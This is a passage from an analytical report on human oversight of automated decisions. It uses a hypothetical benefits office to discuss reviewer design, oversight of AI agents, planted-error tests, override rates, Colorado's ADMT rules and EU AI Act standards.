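### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed a broader design in 2023. He borrowed from theories of democracy the idea that institutions earn trust by preparing for error and self-interest, including those of the overseers. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

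- *Justification*: the organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- *Periodic mandates*: overseers serve limited terms or rotate.
- *Collective decisions*: several people or bodies share the oversight.
- *Limited competence*: each body has a narrow mandate.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: affected people can go to court.
- *Transparency*: the organisation discloses whether the oversight is genuine or symbolic, whether it relies on AI itself, and how it performed in tests.

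Rotation would make reviewers less likely to become attached to the software or to the managers who bought it, but it could also remove experienced people, who were less easily misled in the knee MRI study. Term limits therefore suit auditors and review panels (Laux's examples) better than they suit officials who handle individual files.

The arrangement is expensive, and it can fail if the organisation's norms are biased, because rotating staff or adding colleagues then brings in people who share the bias. Laux presents it as a framework for local designs and does not promise that it will make AI systems risk-free. The framework is still a scholarly proposal, although the EU Charter already guarantees access to a court.

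### Justification and public approval before use

Green proposes shifting the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify both the algorithm and the proposed human oversight in a written report, and could use the system only after public review and approval. The oversight would be presumed ineffective until the agency proved otherwise.

The report would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it violates fundamental rights however accurate the algorithm is. Green mentions facial recognition by the police as an example. If the use is permissible in principle, the agency would consider how far the algorithm deserves trust and how much the decision depends on individual judgement:

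| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Judging whether a claimant's explanation is credible requires discretion, so the benefits office would belong in the right-hand column. Its officials would have to work without the software unless research showed that it improved their decisions.

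The agency would also have to test people and the algorithm together before using the algorithm. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who would do the job. For the approval stage, he cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

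Green's proposal would make it harder to blame frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's proposal, people would ask why the department had adopted the system.

In a proportionality case, the report would give the court evidence on suitability and necessity that was gathered before anyone was harmed. Public approval would count for less, since a majority can vote for a measure that mainly burdens a minority. The process is slow, and a small town may be unable to afford the experiments. Green accepts that better training and design could improve human oversight, but he thinks even perfect oversight would not justify a system that is unjust when it works correctly.

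### When an AI agent acts many times a minute

All six designs are easier to apply to a system that produces one result at a time than to an AI agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent that reads files, writes to claimants, corrects records and stops payments. At 30 a minute, it would take 14,400 actions in an eight-hour day. An overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need 40 hours to check them all.

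The office can combine several kinds of oversight:

- *After-the-fact oversight*: officials read the agent's log later, usually only a sample. They can find patterns of error but cannot prevent the errors they find. The EDPS adds that mistakes outside the sample may never come to light, and recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.
- *Real-time oversight*: someone watches the agent and can stop it. If she needs a minute to notice a problem and react, the agent takes another 30 actions in the meantime.
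- *Continuous oversight*: software compares every action with fixed limits, blocks those that exceed them and alerts a person. It is fast enough, but it catches only problems that its designers foresaw.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain why the usual emergency measures may fail too. Someone has to specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations. Reversing the agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions leave none. They consider Article 14 of the AI Act naive because it relies on people being able to follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or undo it.

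A person has to approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them. An action is irreversible if the affected person may be unable to recover from it. Stopping a claimant's payment qualifies because she may lose her flat before the office restarts it, even though restarting it takes one click. Correcting a misspelt street name does not count as irreversible.

If 1% of the agent's actions are irreversible, 144 a day need approval. At three minutes each, this takes one person about seven hours. If each decision needs 20 minutes, as a contested fraud file might, the office needs six people. Approval in advance makes real review possible, but an overworked approver can still treat it as a formality. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can cost so much that it removes the main advantage of using an agent.

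*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority has adopted a simpler rule, the "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. The rule comes from computer security, where people worry that someone will hide instructions for the agent in a document it reads. The benefits agent does all three, since it reads claimants' letters, sees their bank records and stops their income. The office could let it prepare decisions but give it no technical permission to carry them out.

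Classifying risk by sector is less reliable. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form of oversight to the level of risk and consider a human on the loop suitable for detecting financial fraud, partly because review before every decision causes delay. That form of oversight may suit a bank that blocks a card for ten minutes. The benefits agent also detects fraud, but its mistakes can leave someone without money for food.

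None of the judgments discussed above concerned an AI agent, but responsibility is likely to stay with the organisation that uses one. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for the security and data protection risks of highly autonomous agents.

### Redesigning the benefits review

The benefits office can make its existing review defensible without an agent by combining several of the designs. At present, one official confirms all 300 flags a day. If 60 of the flagged claimants are being overpaid and 240 are innocent, all 300 lose their payments.

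The new procedure works as follows:

1. The software reports a specific discrepancy, such as an undeclared account, and attaches the record. It shows no score.
2. The office tells the claimant that software found the discrepancy and gives her three weeks to explain it. Her payments continue.
3. If her reply does not settle the matter, an official compares it with the records and written criteria. The official gives reasons whether she proposes to stop the payments or continue them.
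4. A colleague decides separately, without seeing her conclusion. He also receives some files that she has cleared, so he cannot guess it. The payments stop only if both agree.
5. Neither official has a target or bonus for stopping payments. Either can suspend a type of flag that keeps proving wrong.
6. The claimant receives the reasons and can appeal to someone outside the unit, who can restore her payments while the appeal is pending.

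Suppose that 200 of the innocent claimants clear up the matter by letter, and that checking each reply takes three minutes. This leaves 100 files, which take 20 minutes each. The first official proposes stopping payments in 54 of the 60 real cases and, wrongly, in 10 of the 40 innocent ones. Her colleague receives these 64 files and 16 that she cleared. He agrees with her on 50 of the real cases and 4 of the innocent ones. (He errs more often on those 10 innocent files than she did on the 40, because files that misled one person are likely to be harder.)

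| Per day | Old review | New review |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which payments stop | 60 | 50 |
| Innocent claimants who lose their payments | 240 | 4 |
| Officials needed | 1 | 9 to 10 |

Spending 20 minutes on every flag would take 13 or 14 people. The new review needs fewer because the letters resolve two thirds of the cases. The figures are invented, and the office would have to replace them with its own.

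A court could still reject the scheme. It would probably find the scheme suitable, since it identifies most of the real cases. On necessity, the claimant could no longer say that the office had failed to try real review, but she could argue that a simple comparison with payroll records would find as many cases without anyone looking at bank accounts. Four wrong decisions a day still add up to about 1,000 a year, so in balancing, the court would want to know how quickly the appeals work and how much the office recovers from the real cases.

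### When not to deploy

An authority should not use a system if the case for it depends on reviewers it cannot provide. The new review needs nine or ten officials for 300 flags a day. With only two, the office could review about 64 a day and would have to limit the software to that number. If parliament will not pay for even two officials, the office should keep its ordinary checks and leave the software off.

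The same applies if nobody can find out what produced a flag. Nannini and colleagues similarly think that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

Human review also cannot fix harms that do not come from errors. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, and Green would ban facial recognition by the police. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* took a more permissive view of two police deployments of it. But even perfect review cannot make a system proportionate if the data analysis is itself disproportionate, as in the German police case.

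## How can anyone prove that oversight is real?

Suppose the benefits office introduces the new review and a claimant loses her payments under it. The office tells the court that two officials examined her file. She suspects that both simply agreed with the software. Nobody can observe what the officials were thinking, so the court needs other evidence, and the outcome may depend on who has to supply it.

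### Proving automation bias under the AI Act

Laux and Ruschemeier ask how anyone could enforce the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. They start by noting that the duty falls on the provider, who controls only some of the causes of the bias. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions. But psychologists also attribute the bias to workload, tiredness, training and task difficulty, which depend largely on the deployer. The software company can put a warning about over-reliance on the benefits official's screen, but it cannot reduce her workload of 300 files a day.

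Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty, reading Article 14 together with Article 26(2), which covers overseers' competence and training. They fear that providers will treat it as only a duty to notify, which a sentence in the manual would satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, proof that reviewers over-relied on a system could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer breached its duty.

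A single decision will rarely prove over-reliance. If the official wrongly confirms a flag, she may have trusted the software too much, or she may have misread a bank statement, which could happen without any software. Psychologists usually need many decisions to identify a bias, and they often run experiments to get them. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting an office's reviews as an experiment would usually cost too much and take too long. A standard test of individual reviewers might one day be cheaper, but psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, a test for unconscious bias, predicts behavior.

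The court may not know the right answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example in which a provider promises that its system will select minority applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. By the provider's measure, a reviewer who accepts this list has missed an unfair result. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may think the selection was fair. A judge would apply EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. If the provider, employer and judge all define a fair outcome differently, it is hard to say that the reviewer failed to correct an error.

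The benefits case is easier in this respect because the undeclared account belongs to either the claimant or her mother, but the office will not learn which unless somebody investigates.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses to examine the conditions in which the reviewers worked. Articles 11 to 13 of the AI Act, on technical documentation, record-keeping and transparency, should give these experts material to examine. They could read what the reviewers learned about automation bias and check time stamps for lapses of attention. If the log shows that the official confirmed 40 flags in three minutes, an expert could doubt that she read the files without running an experiment. A slower pace is harder to interpret, since she may have left a file open without reading it.

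The CJEU would also depend on expert witnesses, because it is reluctant to establish facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In earlier cases involving scientific uncertainty, it considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. Its reliance on the parties' evidence could favour the office, which holds the logs and can probably afford a psychologist more easily than the claimant.

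### Checklists and empirical tests

A supervisory authority may have to assess an office's oversight before anyone goes to court. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible methods on a scale from simple checklists to full empirical tests.

An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Such checks are cheap and resemble existing audits. But the benefits office could truthfully answer yes to all three questions while forbidding its official to reject a score. A longer list could include her instructions, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end. It could go on to cover particular skills or the maximum length of a shift.

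In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation. Such tests show whether the oversight works, but they require people trained in experimental methods. The results may not apply in another office, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests as the software and staff change.

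Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would suit the different defects in oversight. An inspector can find out that an official lacks authority by reading her instructions, and there is little point in testing how well she spots errors if she isn't allowed to act on them. Over-reliance doesn't show up in the instructions, so it needs a test. But a checklist can give clear results even when oversight is poor, so inspectors would also have to test some offices whose paperwork looks fine.

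### An invented planted-error test

The benefits office could test its officials by planting errors among their files. In an example with invented figures, the office adds 200 fictitious files with incorrect software flags to the officials' normal work. The officials reject 130 of these flags and confirm the other 70, so they catch 65% of the planted errors.

Another 200 files would probably give a slightly different result. The usual formula for a 95% interval shows how much uncertainty this creates:

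0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 72%. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. If the office had planted only 20 errors and the officials had caught 13, the interval would run from about 44% to 86%, too wide to distinguish a mediocre review from a good one.

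The result is strong evidence that the officials do not approve everything. If the government had told parliament that they would catch nine errors in ten, it would also be strong evidence that they fall well short of that. If the software wrongly flags 240 claimants a day and the officials do as well on those files as on the planted ones, 84 innocent people a day still lose their payments, or between about 67 and 101 allowing for the interval.

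The test does not show whether the officials can tell right flags from wrong ones. Someone who rejected 65% of all flags at random would also catch about 130 of the planted errors. The office should therefore plant 200 correct flags as well. If the officials reject only 20 of those, they can tell the two kinds apart, but if they reject 130, they are guessing.

The 65% average may also hide a weakness at catching one type of error. Suppose the software confused two people with the same name in 100 of the wrong files and misread irregular wages in the other 100. The officials might catch 90 of the mistaken identities but only 40 of the wage errors. If most of the software's real errors concern wages, the officials will catch fewer than 65% of them. The office also can't plant a type of error that nobody there has thought of.

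Officials who suspect a test may work more carefully than usual. The interval also assumes that the 200 results are independent. If five officials handled 40 files each and one of them missed nearly everything, 65% is a poor guide to how the next recruit will perform.

The test also doesn't prove that automation bias caused the 70 misses, since the officials might have made the same mistakes without the software. To find out, the office would have to give the same files to comparable officials without the software's flag, much as the knee MRI study compared readings with and without AI. Statistics can't show whether 65% is enough. A court would have to decide that when it weighs the harm to claimants whose cases officials still get wrong.

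The burden of testing depends on the size of the office. At 20 minutes per file, 400 test files take about 133 hours, or roughly 18 working days for one official, plus the time needed to design them. That is modest for an office that handles 300 flags a day, but a small company would have to review far more invented applicants than the six people it hires in a year.

### Override rates as evidence

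An override rate is much easier to obtain than a test result, because the office can read it from its logs. A low rate might mean that the reviewers approve everything, but the rate alone doesn't prove whether the review is good or bad. Three invented offices illustrate this. Each has reviewed 1,000 outputs and overridden 20, a rate of 2%.

| | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
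|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The reviewers in office A are perfect. Those in office B miss nine errors out of ten, and those in office C double the number of errors.

The override rate becomes useful once the court knows how often the software is wrong. If independent checks show that 20% of its outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 2% of them all, the reviewers must be missing at least 90% of the errors. Time stamps can also help, because a reviewer who has never overridden anything and spends four seconds on each file is probably not reading the files.

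A high override rate is equally ambiguous, and making one a target would be a mistake. If courts treated a 5% rate as a sign of real review, an office could tell its officials to reject every twentieth flag.

### Colorado's presumption

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber because the company could not show that its staff's reviews made a difference. Colorado has written a similar burden into its rules for businesses. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, SB 26-189. The Act applies when software materially influences an important decision about someone, such as one on a job or loan.

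The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. Even if an employer says that the manager made up her own mind, the Act applies if the output was more than a minimal factor in her decision.

The Colorado Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the business reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The business can rebut this with evidence about the review, including that:

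- the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information besides the output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- she had the authority to conduct her own review, and the expertise;
- the business made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list. Employers might not avoid the rules by hiding the scores from the manager and using them only to shorten her list, because using an output to filter or narrow the information considered may count as material influence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant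 Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

The first three kinds of evidence resemble a checklist, with the advantage of covering authority and time, but none of them shows how accurate the review is. A manager who sees a low score before an interview may ask harder questions, and her notes will still look like an independent analysis. An employer could produce the last kind of evidence by occasionally departing from a ranking, a weakness it shares with all override figures.

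Businesses objected to the presumption before the Department adopted it. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at the October hearing disagreed about cases where the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some wanted the Department to ask whether the reviewer had relied on the output, instead of treating the output alone as evidence of influence. Writing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower presumption, closer to the wording of the Act, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The businesses have a point, because a careful manager will often agree with an accurate score. But the manager knows what she read and the rejected applicant does not, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence.

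If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the Act covers the tool, but this does not establish that the employer discriminated or chose the wrong person. Staney reports that a rejected applicant must then receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can also request a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without help from AI. An employer may refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable, but must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review. Witnesses at the hearing also asked whether to judge this later review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Judging it by the outcome would penalise careful reviewers who find that the original decision was right.

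It is also uncertain when enforcement will begin. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but only the Attorney General can enforce it, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court and had 28 days from the rules' adoption to move for an injunction. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court decides that motion. The rules become final 20 days after publication, and Staney wrote on 3 December that they were not yet final.

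### The state's burden in a proportionality case

The presumption would not help the benefits claimant even if she lived in Colorado. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department said in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded activities relating to fraud-prevention technology.

The proportionality test gives her a similar advantage. She has to show that the measure limits her rights, and the state then has to justify the limit. In *Oakes*, Canada's Supreme Court placed this burden on whoever defends the limit and required proof on the balance of probabilities. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the government's reasons for an interference are "relevant and sufficient".

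Judges did not develop these rules for human review of AI, so applying them to it is a reconstruction. If the office cites its officials' review as a safeguard, the review is part of its justification, and the office should have to show that the review works. If it has kept no logs and run no tests, the court should assess the scheme as though the review corrected no errors. The claimant would not have to prove that a particular official suffered from automation bias. Similarly, in the SyRI case, the Dutch government lost largely because it kept secret the information the court needed to assess its justification.

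| | Colorado's rules | Proportionality test |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden | A business that uses the software | The state |
| What brings it into play | The business reviewed a score or similar output | The measure limits a right |
| What the defender has to show | The output did not materially influence the decision | The limit on the right is justified |
| Result if it fails | The Act's duties apply, but the decision may stand | The limit is unlawful |

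A new scheme has no logs, so the state may at first have an excuse for lacking evidence, but that excuse weakens with time. An office that has run its software for two years, and could have tested its officials with 200 planted errors in a few weeks, cannot easily argue that nobody knows how well they oversee it.

### European harmonised standards

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the standard on human oversight were only a checklist, a provider could benefit from the presumption without showing that any overseer had ever caught an error.

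Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep their knowledge up to date. A standard might list causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They suggest testing each oversight scheme could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators and standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system.

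They also point out that some systems may avoid these requirements altogether. Article 6(3) exempts certain systems from the high-risk class if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk. One exemption covers software that is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider needs no prior approval from an authority, and the Act does not define proper review. In Colorado, by contrast, a business that shows its decision-maker a score starts from the presumption that the score had an influence.

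The European standards are late, which is one reason EU legislators postponed the Act's oversight duties. Langer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a "Trustworthiness Framework", and that an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was a draft. An international standard creates the presumption of conformity only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

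Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. They also worry that small businesses will be unable to tell whether they comply and may hesitate to use AI.

Even a demanding standard would leave a gap, because the presumption in Article 40 covers the requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. The benefits office would still need its own instructions, logs and test results to show that its officials can and do reject wrong flags.
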